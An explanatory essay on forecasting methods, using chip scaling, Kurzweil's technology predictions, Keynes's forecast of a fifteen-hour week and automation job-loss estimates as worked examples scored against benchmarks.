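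The current obstacle is that flat transistors can't shrink much further, so manufacturers are stacking them. *IBM creates world's first sub-1nm computer chip* (Greene, 2026) reports that IBM has used a stacked design to fit 100 billion transistors onto a chip the size of a fingernail. The chip research centre imec has a roadmap that runs to a "0.3 nanometre" generation in 2038, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026). These figures are names for manufacturing generations, not measurements. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, so no working part of a transistor is that small. imec now defines progress by the area of a whole cell of circuitry, because the shrinking of individual parts no longer captures it. A roadmap like this is good evidence that engineers know of a way to continue, but weaker evidence of when each generation will arrive.

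### Why clock speed stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. In *Keynote Transcript*, Intel's chief executive Andrew Grove (1996) forecast clock speeds and transistor counts for 2011. He said the estimates rested on past performance, existing technology and the laws of physics.

| Quantity | Intel's chip in 1996 | Forecast for 2011 | Implied doubling time | Outcome |
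|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 5.5 million | 1 billion | 2.0 years | Newest chips got there around 2005 |
| Clock speed | 200 MHz | 10 GHz | 2.7 years | 2.6 GHz in a fast laptop in 2010 |

The date for a billion transistors comes from Fortune (2014). Grove was more cautious about clock speed than about transistors, but only the clock-speed forecast failed.

The reason is heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. Shrinking every dimension to 0.7 of its old size halves the transistor's area and reduces its capacitance to 0.7 of its old value. For decades, engineers could also lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value and raise the clock speed by a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43, so the power per transistor fell to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old value. Half the power in half the area means the same heat per square millimetre, so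 each generation was about 40% faster without running hotter. Moore had noticed in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area.

This depended on the voltage falling every time. Once it reached about one volt, designers could not lower it much further without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. With a fixed voltage, the same shrink and rise in clock speed give 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.0. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Cooling couldn't keep up, and manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed.

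Intel was still forecasting 10 GHz shortly before this happened. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reports that when the company's fastest design ran at 1.5 GHz and 1.7 volts, Intel claimed future processors would have at least 400 million transistors, run at 10 GHz and need less than one volt. Chips soon passed 400 million transistors, but no mass-market processor has reached 10 GHz.

That forecast has a log error of +1.35 against the 2010 laptop, while "no change" from 1.5 GHz has an error of −0.55, so the forecast's skill is about −1.5. The skill would still be −0.2 against a 3.5 GHz desktop chip. Grove's earlier forecast has a skill of about 0.5 against the 2010 laptop, because clock speeds rose a long way between 1996 and the stall. A method can therefore score well from one starting date and badly from another a few years later, even when it forecasts the same 10 GHz.

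The nearest-limit check could have revealed the problem, but only if someone had applied it to clock speed. The clock forecast depended on both transistor size and voltage continuing to fall, and voltage had little room left to fall even though transistors could still shrink a lot.

### Computing power by other routes

Designers used the extra transistors to do more work in each step. This approach had already beaten one forecast before clock speeds stalled. In 1989 Intel's engineers projected that a 1996 processor would have 8 million transistors and run 100 million instructions per second. The actual chip ran 400 million with 5.5 million transistors, and Grove credited the speed to designs that handled several instructions at once. After the stall, manufacturers put several processors on each chip. Graphics chips (GPUs) went further, with large numbers of simple calculating units working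 in parallel.

Measures of total computing power therefore kept rising. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* reports that the capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, a period that runs past the end of clock-speed growth. AI chips have doubled in performance every 2.3 years, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Rahman attributes this to more transistors, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design, and counts simpler number formats as an additional gain.

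Most buyers care more about price than speed. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power bought by an average dollar of AI chip spending rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. In an earlier study of GPUs, Epoch AI found a doubling every 2.46 years. The two figures cover different sets of chips, so the difference doesn't prove that progress has sped up, but neither is a sign that it has stopped.

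These figures use the peak performance on a chip's specification sheet, and real programs run slower. They also don't show that computing power per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Someone with only the first six quarters of data could easily have concluded that the trend had ended.

Parallel chips are excellent for graphics and AI, where the work splits into many independent calculations. But a program in which every step depends on the one before runs little faster on a hundred processors than on one. For people running such programs, progress slowed sharply in the mid-2000s. Before saying that computing has or hasn't hit a limit, a forecaster needs to specify which quantity and what kind of work they mean.

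### The money behind the trend

Moore's law continues because firms pay to develop each new generation of chips, not because a physical force drives it. Firms recover that cost only if chips get cheaper to use. Moore explained the economics in a 1997 speech, published as Intel's *Keynote Transcript*. Chip makers in effect sell silicon by area, at around a billion dollars an acre. If the price of an acre stays roughly the same, fitting twice as many transistors on it halves the price of each.

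Intel was already spending $5 billion on research and capital projects in 1996, according to CNN Money (1997), and starting up a new $2 billion factory about every nine months. It built the factories two years before it needed them, without knowing whether the demand would come. This made the trend partly self-fulfilling, because a firm that expected its rivals to keep pace had to invest enough to do the same. Grove said this worked only if large numbers of people kept buying.

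Spending today is far larger. Sales of the chips in Epoch AI's data rose sixteenfold in under three years, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Another sixteenfold rise would bring sales to nearly $4 trillion a year by late 2028, more than a tenth of US GDP. Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long.

The implications for computing power per dollar are less certain. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with its GB300 from 2025. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Over nine years that also works out at 49% a year, and for most of that time spending was a small fraction of today's. The trend evidently doesn't depend on spending growing sixteenfold every three years. It may still depend on spending growing,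 but this is untested because the record contains no long period in which spending shrank.

### Forecasting the hardware and forecasting its use

Forecasting what people will do with machines is harder than forecasting the machines themselves. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is a useful case because he did both and gave dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made predictions for 2009 and several later decades, reasoning mainly from the growth of computing power.

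Kurzweil graded his own predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). The table shows five he made for 2009, with his verdicts and the evidence he gave.

| Prediction for 2009 | His grade | His evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer makes a trillion calculations a second | Correct | Possible with a graphics card costing about $500 |
| The top supercomputers make 20 million billion calculations a second | Essentially correct | The machine he cited ran at just over one million billion; IBM planned a 20 million billion one for 2012 |
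| People create most text by dictation | Partially correct | Good dictation apps for phones had just appeared; most text was not dictated |
| Spoken-language interfaces are everywhere | Partially correct | They existed but were not yet everywhere |
| People use glasses that project images onto the retina | Correct | Military units and a few companies had them |

The personal computer forecast was very good for one made ten years ahead. The supercomputer forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 20, but only about three years early. The dictation forecast still had not come true three years after its target date. Phones soon had the computing power and software to take dictation, but people mostly kept typing. Typing is private and silent, and many people work out what they want to say as they write, none of which appears in a graph of computing power.

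Kurzweil's hardware forecasts get worse further out. For 2019, he predicted that a $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) would make 20 million billion calculations a second. Per dollar, that is 5,000 times his figure for 2009, which implies a doubling every ten months. At the Epoch AI rate given earlier, computing per dollar improves 17-fold in a decade. In early 2023, the equivalent $6,000 spent on AI chips bought about a hundredth of the speed he had predicted for 2019, counting calculations in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Kurzweil believed that the growth rate itself was rising, and this produced a far larger error than a plain extrapolation would have.

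His next forecast predicted slower progress but was probably still too fast. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second by the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If that number grows 49% a year, it will reach his figure around 2043, or around 2040 if it grows 66% a year.

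### Why the graders disagree

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers gave much lower scores in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), which split the same book's predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers working from randomised lists rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

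Much of the gap comes from different grading rules. Kurzweil counted predictions as correct if he expected them to come true within a year or two, because his critics had thought them decades away. Armstrong also allowed two extra years, but the prediction had to be true by 2011, so the supercomputer prediction fails under his rules though it passes under Kurzweil's. Armstrong told graders to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have and to give no benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil claimed success for "most portable computers do not have keyboards" by counting cameras and music players as computers, but a reader in 1999 would probably have pictured laptops.

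Neither percentage measures forecasting skill in the sense of the first section, because neither is compared with a benchmark. Armstrong's graders gave full marks for easy statements, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as much as a surprising claim. One volunteer pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and conventional local roads. The first prediction was false and the second true, so he was half right even though the idea of intelligent roads had failed. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing power, so the 147 predictions amount to far fewer independent tests.

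A later commenter on Armstrong's post, looking at the 2019 predictions in 2020, thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation, for example, had started to work well within the previous few years. The dictation forecast still failed because it was about the share of text that people dictate, which depends on their habits, and not just about whether speech recognition would work, which it eventually did, some years late. The published gradings should separate forecasts of capabilities from forecasts of habits, but they don't, and a forecaster who is right about a capability can still be badly wrong about the habit.

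### How each method did

Outcome extrapolation worked well for transistor counts once Moore had corrected the rate, and it has worked for computing power per dollar. It failed for clock speed despite decades of steady growth, and even a longer record would not have helped, because the voltage limit wasn't in the data.

Driver extrapolation has a more mixed record than the first section might suggest. The link from smaller transistors to faster clocks was physical and didn't depend on anyone's choices, but it still broke. A fixed link is safe only within the conditions that produced it. Machine capabilities followed computing power loosely, with delays. The link from capabilities to what people do all day was the weakest, and Kurzweil's predictions about it were the hardest to grade.

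Structural reasoning explains why total computing power kept growing after clock speed stalled. Customers were paying for finished work, so when one way of increasing computing power stopped working, firms had a strong reason to invest in another. Kurzweil argued the same about computing in general, saying that the pressure to find a successor grows when a technology runs out of room to improve. He was right about the direction, but his argument gave no date or rate, and the rate he added was far too high. In his 1975 revision, Moore listed the sources of past growth and asked which was running out, and he got the rate nearly right without considering customers.

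## Modelling how people respond, with working hours as the example

Moore could forecast chips well without modelling his customers. Working hours are different, because they depend on what people choose to do when their pay rises. A structural forecast builds that choice into the calculation, in four steps:

- **Driver:** Choose the quantity that moves the outcome and forecast it. For working hours this is usually output per hour.
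- **Response:** State what people will do as the driver changes, and why.
- **Size:** Find evidence of how strongly they respond, using only what was known at the time of the forecast.
- **Solution:** Combine the driver and the response to calculate the outcome, then repeat with the weakest and strongest plausible response.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes reasoned carefully about the driver and the response when he wrote about a fifteen-hour week, but he gave no evidence for how large the response would be.

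### What Keynes forecast

According to Crafts's *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), Keynes first planned the argument as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys. He published it in 1930 as *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*.

Keynes forecast that the driver, living standards in "progressive countries", would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He thought technical efficiency was growing by more than 1% a year and supposed that capital might grow by 2%, but he didn't show how he combined them. Economists today usually give capital a weight of about one third. With that weight, his rates give growth of about 1.67% a year, or a fivefold rise in a century if the population stays constant, which is within his range.

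Keynes forecast that people would eventually have enough. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by feeling superior to others. He wrote that relative needs might be insatiable, but that people would meet their absolute needs and then prefer to spend their energy on other things.

Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out whatever work remained, not as an estimate of how much work the economy would need. He thought people had striven for so long that they would be unhappy with nothing to do, and that three hours a day would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* points out that people usually misquote him on this.

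Keynes didn't clearly date the fifteen-hour week either. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, argues that Keynes was describing a gradual change and did not expect fifteen hours to be normal by 2030. Economists usually judge the forecast against 2030 anyway, because that is the date of the much richer economy he described.

### How the two halves did

Keynes's income forecast was very good. Crafts reports that British GDP per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, and consumption per person was 4.7 times higher. At that pace, GDP per person would rise 7.8-fold in a century. Bibow finds that by 2023 America and Western Europe were at least as rich as Keynes had predicted. Keynes had assumed there would be no important wars, but the forecast held despite the Second World War.

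Keynes's income forecast also beat a sensible benchmark, the continuation of past growth, with a skill of 0.78. Keynes thought that Western living standards had risen about fourfold in the modern era. If that growth began around 1700, the same pace would have raised British incomes by only 62% between 1931 and 2011, whereas the middle of his forecast range implies a fourfold rise.

The hours forecast was very bad. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a fall of 26%. Keynes's forecast of fifteen hours a week, or 780 a year, implied a fall of 69%. Boppart and Krusell say Keynes was right that hours would fall but "wildly off quantitatively".

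Working men gained only 20% more time outside paid work per week, while Keynes's forecast implied 52%, but Crafts also counts retirement. A 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect fewer than five years of retirement, compared with more than sixteen for a 20-year-old man in 2011. Over a whole adult life, expected time outside paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than the 53% Crafts estimates Keynes would have forecast.

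Crafts constructed that 53% figure, because Keynes made no lifetime forecast. It assumes a fifteen-hour week until 65, full retirement afterwards and the death rates of 1961, and it counts housework as free time. With housework excluded, leisure rose by about 42%, against the 57% that Keynes might have expected. That gap is uncertain because the housework figure for 1931 is an educated guess.

### Income and substitution effects

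How strongly people respond to higher pay depends on the balance between the income effect (richer people want more free time) and the substitution effect (an hour off costs more in lost pay), both described in the first section. A worker who earns $20 an hour for 40 hours makes $800 a week. If her pay doubled to $40 an hour, both effects would apply. If she instead inherited an income of $800 a week and still earned $20 an hour, only the income effect would apply, and she would probably work somewhat less.

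Unlike the inheritance, the raise also doubles the cost of an hour off, from $20 to $40. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

The size of the net response is the *e* of the first section, the percentage by which hours fall when output per hour rises by 1%. (Boppart and Krusell write it as the Greek letter ν.) If the two effects cancel, *e* is zero and the worker stays at 40 hours. If *e* is 1, she drops to 20 hours and buys no more than before. If it is 0.2, she works 13% less (34.8 hours) and earns 74% more ($1,393).

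In a 1930 article, published the same year as Keynes's essay, the economist Lionel Robbins explained that higher pay can lead people to work either more or less. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo note this in a passage quoted on Econlib, and they think the lives of English gentlemen misled Keynes. A gentleman who lived on land and investments gave up little pay by taking a day off, so he felt mainly the income effect. Most of the grandchildren Keynes wrote about would live on wages, so they would also feel the incentive to work more.

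### Solving for the working week

The first section's formula also works for a total rise over any period:

new hours = old hours × (growth in output per hour)^(−*e*)

where growth is a multiple, such as 8 for an eightfold rise. British full-time workers averaged 47 hours a week in 1929. For the week to shrink to 15 hours while output per hour rises eightfold, *e* must be ln(47/15) ÷ ln(8) = 0.55. If output per hour rises only fourfold, *e* must be 0.82.

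Boppart and Krusell's estimate is far lower. They take productivity growth of 2% a year and a fall in hours of 0.4% a year as rough long-run averages, and solve 1.02^(−*e*) = 0.996 to get about 0.2. They also cite a study of household data that implies 0.18.

Their 0.2 relies on hindsight, because it draws on data from the century that Keynes was trying to forecast. But data available in 1930 also pointed to a weak response. In 1900 the US Department of Labor had published a large survey of wages and hours in many countries. Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, used it to study the years 1870 to 1900 and found that a 10% rise in men's wages went with a working week about 1% shorter, so *e* was about 0.1.

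| Value of *e* | Basis | Weekly hours if output per hour rises fourfold | Weekly hours if it rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two effects cancel | 47 | 47 |
| 0.1 | Wages and hours, 1870–1900 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| 0.2 | Boppart and Krusell | 35.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.55 | Needed for 15 hours with eightfold growth | 21.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.82 | Needed for 15 hours with fourfold growth | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| 1 | People want no more goods than in 1929 | 11.8 | 5.9 |

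Estimates for *e* between 0.1 and 0.2 give a week of 31 to 41 hours. That range is wide, but all of it is at least twice what Keynes suggested. The actual response was also in this range. If British income per person rose 5.15-fold while men's hours fell by 26%, output per hour rose roughly sevenfold, which makes *e* about 0.16. (This ignores the growing share of women in paid work, which would raise it a little.)

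The table treats Keynes's "four to eight times" as output per hour, but he was writing about living standards. People who work about a third as long and live eight times better must produce 25 times as much per hour. On that reading, *e* needs to be only 0.35, or 0.45 for a fourfold rise in living standards. This makes his view of human nature more plausible but his forecast of technology less plausible, because an eightfold rise would require output per hour to grow 3.3% a year for a century. In Britain it grew about 2.5% a year.

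Keynes's income forecast proved right partly because people worked longer hours than he expected. If British men had cut their hours to 780 by 2011, and everyone else had cut theirs in proportion, the same output per hour would have made the country only about 2.2 times richer than in 1931.

### Other forecasts of a short week

Many of Keynes's contemporaries expected even less work. The Roots of Progress lists several, mostly from a 1934 book by the American economist Stuart Chase:

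- The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour day.
- The technocrats, who wanted engineers to run the economy, promised a sixteen-hour week and $20,000 a year for every North American family.
- Walter Polakov thought four six-hour days would be enough, for fifty weeks a year.
- The inventor Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans working 364 hours a year could meet the whole country's survival needs.

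Fuller's figure is a pure driver extrapolation. He fixed the amount of goods at bare necessities and divided it by what machines could produce, as in the bottom row of the table. It might have been right as a statement about capacity. The Roots of Progress doubts that all of these people meant to predict actual working hours. Chase, for example, wanted to show how much the existing economy wasted.

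Having many such forecasts shouldn't have made anyone more confident in a short week, because they came from the same few decades and mostly shared the same reasoning. If one was wrong about what people wanted, the others probably were too.

### Extending the record of hours instead

A forecaster in 1930 could have ignored motives and extended the past trend in working hours. Huberman and Minns's weekly series, which covers full-time production workers outside farming from 1870, can be used to test that approach. Its first American figure, 62.0 hours, seems reliable because two nineteenth-century reports on manufacturing, tabulated by the economic historian Robert Whaples, give 61.1 and 63.0.

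Between 1870 and 1929, weekly hours fell by 0.32% a year in Britain and 0.43% in the United States. The table extends those rates, and the equivalent ones for yearly hours, past 1929. The series ends in 2000, so that is the latest year for a fair test. In Keynes's column, hours fall by a constant percentage each year from their 1929 level to 15 a week, or 780 a year, in 2030.

| | 1929 | Trend forecast for 2000 | Keynes's path in 2000 | Actual in 2000 | Trend forecast for 2026 |
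|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, weekly | 47.0 | 37.3 | 21 | 42.0 (men), 38.9 (women) | 34.3 |
| United States, weekly | 48.0 | 35.3 | 21 | 43.3 (men), 37.2 (women) | 31.5 |
| Britain, yearly | 2,257 | 1,776 | 1,070 | 1,653 | 1,626 |
| United States, yearly | 2,316 | 1,633 | 1,080 | 1,878 | 1,437 |

The trend was more accurate than "no change" in all four rows. Its skill score was 0.47 for the British week and 0.25 for the American one (taking the midpoint of men and women as the outcome). For yearly hours, it was 0.77 for Britain and 0.33 for America. Keynes's path was less accurate than "no change" in every row, with scores between −0.4 and −3.3.

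The yearly figures aren't strictly comparable, because those up to 1929 cover full-time workers and the later ones include part-timers. Huberman and Minns calculate that including part-timers lowers the Danish figure for 2000 by 161 hours. Adding 161 hours to the British figure would still leave it within 40 hours of the trend, but adding them to the US figure would move it further from the trend.

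Recent figures are harder to match to the old series. Human Progress's *Working hours in wealthy countries declined by half over last 150 years* gives a current range of 1,300 to 1,800 hours a year in rich countries, which includes both 2026 forecasts. The American payroll week of 34.4 hours is about three hours above the trend forecast, even though part-time jobs pull its average down.

The trend's success depends heavily on the choice of years. Almost nothing happened to British hours before the First World War. They were 56.9 a week in 1870, 56.0 in 1913 and 47.0 in 1929. In the United States, about three quarters of the fall came after 1913. Here are the forecasts for 2030 from different parts of the same record:

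| Years used | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 45 hours | 42 hours |
| 1870–1929 | 34 hours | 31 hours |
| 1913–1929 | 16 hours | 14 hours |

Extrapolating the trend from the most recent sixteen years gives almost exactly Keynes's fifteen hours. Nothing in the essay suggests he did this calculation, but it shows that his number was less eccentric in 1930 than it seems now. In the United States, hours fell below his path for a while, to 37.3 a week in 1938, when his path implied about 43.

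A forecaster who thought about the cause could have avoided relying on the shortest record. Pay can't explain a fall from 56 to 47 hours in sixteen years, because with an *e* of 0.1, British wages would have had to rise nearly sixfold. Huberman and Minns point instead to politics, including wider voting rights, stronger unions and the campaign for an eight-hour day, which the new International Labour Organization adopted as a common standard in 1919. A country can adopt an eight-hour day only once. The full record's reasonable forecast owed as much to luck as to method, because it spread that one-off cut over 59 years.

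Huberman and Minns also tried a structural hindcast, applying the relation between wages and hours from 1870 to 1900 to actual wages for 1970 to 2000. The resulting weekly hours were within 10% of the real ones. But the model predicted that Europeans would work slightly longer weeks than Americans, Canadians and Australians in 2000, when European men actually worked almost four hours less. The fit on the overall level is also suspiciously good, because with an *e* of 0.1, hours could have fallen from 60 in 1900 to 43 in 1970 only if pay had risen more than twentyfold.

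### Why people kept working

Economists have proposed many explanations for the error in Keynes's forecast of working hours. A 2008 essay collection on the subject included contributions from four Nobel laureates. *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"* (Holt, 2024) lists six explanations that Bibow considers plausible, and they overlap a good deal. Each could be true of some people, so it helps to ask how much of the error each could explain.

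In 2000, Americans worked the longest year in Huberman and Minns's sample, at 1,878 hours, and the Dutch the shortest, at 1,352. National differences in taxes, unions or holidays can help explain that gap. But even the Dutch worked 73% more than the 780 hours Keynes forecast, so most of his error must come from something rich countries have in common.

**New wants** are the most obvious candidate. Washing machines and cars were spreading as Keynes wrote, and workers wanted the money to buy them. Leisure also required spending, on things from sports equipment to flights. A forecaster in 1930 could not have listed the products of 2030, but could have seen that people had been spending most of their gains on new things for generations, and Keynes had no evidence that this was about to stop.

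**Status** is the explanation Keynes himself supplied. He said the wish to be superior might be insatiable, but he based his forecast on needs that people feel whatever others have. He may have underestimated how much people spend to keep up with others. The evidence is mixed. Between 1870 and 1900, greater wage inequality was associated with longer hours in the United States and Canada, holding wages constant. Huberman and Minns think workers there were imitating richer groups. In Britain, Belgium, Denmark and Italy, greater inequality was associated with shorter hours.

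**Better jobs** would have been much harder to foresee. The economic historian Robert Gordon, quoted by The Roots of Progress, classes 47% of American jobs in 1910 as disagreeable (mostly farming, manual labour and domestic service), compared with 3% in 2009. If work is pleasant, people have less reason to escape it. British time diaries fit this idea. In 1974, highly educated men did 36 minutes less paid work a day than men with little education, and by 2014 they did 13 minutes more. But well-paid people also lose more by taking an hour off, so the diaries can't separate enjoyment from the substitution effect.

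**Unequal gains** might explain some of the American record. If most workers' pay hardly rises, they have little reason to cut their hours, even when average productivity grows. The timing limits how much this can explain, because Americans were already working about 500 hours a year more than Keynes's path implied by 1973, before the rise in American wage inequality that Boppart and Krusell date from the late 1970s.

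**Institutions** better explain differences between countries. Germans worked about 400 hours a year less than Americans in 2000, and Huberman and Minns attribute 45% of that gap to Germany's longer holidays. Unemployment insurance also contributed. European schemes paid benefits to people working reduced hours, so firms in a slump could cut everyone's hours. Early American and Canadian schemes excluded these workers.

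Researchers dispute whether such rules cause long hours or merely reflect what workers wanted. Huberman and Minns lean towards the view that the rules reflect older preferences, which they trace partly to shorter commutes in thinly populated countries. In *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, Henning (2019) uses New Zealand's history to challenge their method and their doubts about government action on hours. A forecaster in 1930 could have known that laws and unions mattered, since they had just helped to shorten the working week, but not which countries would keep pushing for shorter hours.

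**Saving for retirement** is Crafts's own addition. A British man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 years in 2011. To keep the same standard of living in retirement, he now needs about 1.6 times as much in savings or pension rights, so he has more reason than his grandfather had to work longer hours in middle age. Keynes could hardly have allowed for this, because leading population forecasts of the 1930s assumed that death rates above the age of 70 would not fall.

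## Turning an automation forecast into a jobs forecast

Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in the essay where he imagined a fifteen-hour week. He used it for the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Forecasts of such unemployment usually start with a claim about what a machine can do and end with a number of lost jobs, and most of the errors come from the steps in between.

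### From a task to a number of jobs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 bookkeepers and new software can do much of their work. It takes five more steps to get from a headline such as "100,000 jobs at risk" to a jobs forecast.

The first is **adoption**. Firms have to buy the software, fit it into their routines and satisfy regulators. If half of them have done so after ten years, 50,000 jobs are affected. People often use a technology for much less than it can do. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, estimated in 2026 that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs. Actual use of Claude covered 33%.

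The next factor is the **share of the job** the software can do. If it does 60% of a bookkeeper's work, the firms using it need 30,000 fewer bookkeepers to handle the same accounts, which leaves 70,000 jobs.

**Prices and demand** come third. The accounts now take 30% less labour on average. If the price falls by the same percentage, some small businesses that kept their own books will start paying for the service. If these new customers raise the amount of bookkeeping sold by 20%, the country needs 84,000 bookkeepers.

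**New tasks** add some work back. Someone has to check the software's output, and clients may want advice on what the accounts show. If these tasks add a tenth, the total is about 92,000. Over longer periods, whole new occupations appear. The economist David Autor estimates that about six in ten jobs Americans do now didn't exist in 1940, according to SciTechDaily.

The last step is to account for the **movement of workers**. If 8,000 bookkeeping jobs disappear over ten years, retirements and resignations could easily cover the loss, and people who do lose their jobs may find others. Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000 (Autor 2015, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*), but that decline did not cause a matching rise in unemployment. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, a study of Swedish workers between 1985 and 2013, finds that being in a shrinking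 occupation reduced earnings by at most about 2–5% on average, though some workers may have lost much more.

A forecast that accounts for adoption and demand can still show large job losses. If every firm adopted software that did 90% of the work, and nobody wanted more bookkeeping at the lower price, only 10,000 of the original 100,000 jobs would be left.

### The elasticity formula

The demand step often decides whether employment rises or falls. The simplest version of it needs two quantities. *A* is output per worker as a multiple of its starting level, so *A* = 2 means that productivity has doubled. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. (It is a different number from the *e* in the working-hours formula.)

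Assume that prices fall in step with productivity, so the new price is 1/*A* of the old one. Then:

- Quantity sold = (1/*A*)^(−*e*) = *A*^*e*
- Employment = quantity ÷ output per worker = *A*^*e* ÷ *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

Here is what happens when productivity doubles:

| Price elasticity *e* | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
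| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises by 183% | Rises by 41% |

The first row is a driver extrapolation because it assumes customers buy the same amount whatever the price. Most alarming forecasts of job losses use some version of this method.

The formula overstates employment in one respect, because wages are only part of most prices. If they make up half the price and other costs stay the same, doubling productivity cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, the quantity sold then rises by 54% and employment falls by 23%. Employment would hold steady only with an elasticity of about 2.4. But the formula also leaves out growth in population and incomes, which raises demand even at an unchanged price.

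The elasticity of demand can also change as a market matures. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of the American textile, steel and car industries and found that employment at first grew along with productivity, because demand was highly elastic. When cloth became cheaper, people with few clothes bought many more. Once they had enough, further price cuts raised sales only slightly, and automation began to reduce jobs. A forecaster who looked only at the technology, which kept improving throughout, or who extended the rising employment trend would have had no warning of the decline.

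Optimists sometimes cite the job growth in this history and leave out the later losses. Bessen's own paper describes those losses in textiles and steel, yet the introduction to a podcast from the technology think tank ITIF, *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor, With James Bessen* (2020), says that innovation in industries from textiles to banking has "always" expanded the labour force. US manufacturing employment fell from a peak of 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Why AI Won't Automatically Trigger a White-Collar Job Collapse* (2026), which attributes the fall to saturated demand, automation and foreign competition.

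### Forecasts for the whole economy

The natural benchmark for a whole-economy forecast is an unchanged employment rate, with the same share of adults in work as now. Three well-known warnings or studies can be compared with it, but their claims were quite different.

| Forecast | What it claimed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation alarm, 1950s and 1960s | Computers and industrial automation could cause massive job losses | Unemployment fell to 3.5% in the late 1960s |
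| Leontief and Duchin, 1986 | No dramatic unemployment by 2000, on certain conditions | A larger share of adults was in the labour force in 2000 than in 1988 |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, over perhaps a decade or two | Total employment grew by 13% between 2014 and 2024 |

The 1960s alarm led to congressional hearings and a presidential commission. It faded when economic growth picked up, according to a 2022 article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The alarm came without a number or a date, so it can be scored only on direction. The direction was wrong, because the employed share of adults then rose for several decades as more women took paid jobs. There had been earlier alarms too. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a post by the economist Timothy Taylor on his blog Conversable Economist, describes a similar scare in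 1927, and the economist Wassily Leontief began a worried 1982 essay with the Luddites, the hand-weavers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century.

Four years after that essay, Leontief and Duchin published a careful structural forecast. Their input-output model tracked what each industry buys from every other, so they could count the extra workers needed to build the computers as well as those the computers would replace. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the transition. They were right, but assuming an unchanged employment rate would have given the same answer with far less work.

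The current labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is hard to improve on as a forecast. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, tested the official forecast. BLS projected that participation would rise from 65.9% in 1988 to 69.0% in 2000, but it reached only 67.2%, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. BLS still forecast the size of the labour force almost exactly, at 141.1 million against an actual 140.9 million, but only because the Census Bureau had underestimated the population by enough to cancel the error.

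Assuming a constant participation rate can also lead to errors. Participation is now 62.6%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, so a forecast that carried forward the rate from 2000 would be about 7% too high. Population ageing explains much of the fall.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is the most famous of these numbers and the one readers most often misunderstand. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) describes the method. With advice from machine learning experts, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then identified characteristics that the safe occupations shared, such as negotiation, originality and caring for others, and used these to score 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of American jobs in occupations that scored above 70%. It describes what machines might be able to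 do, so it covers none of the five steps from task to job count.

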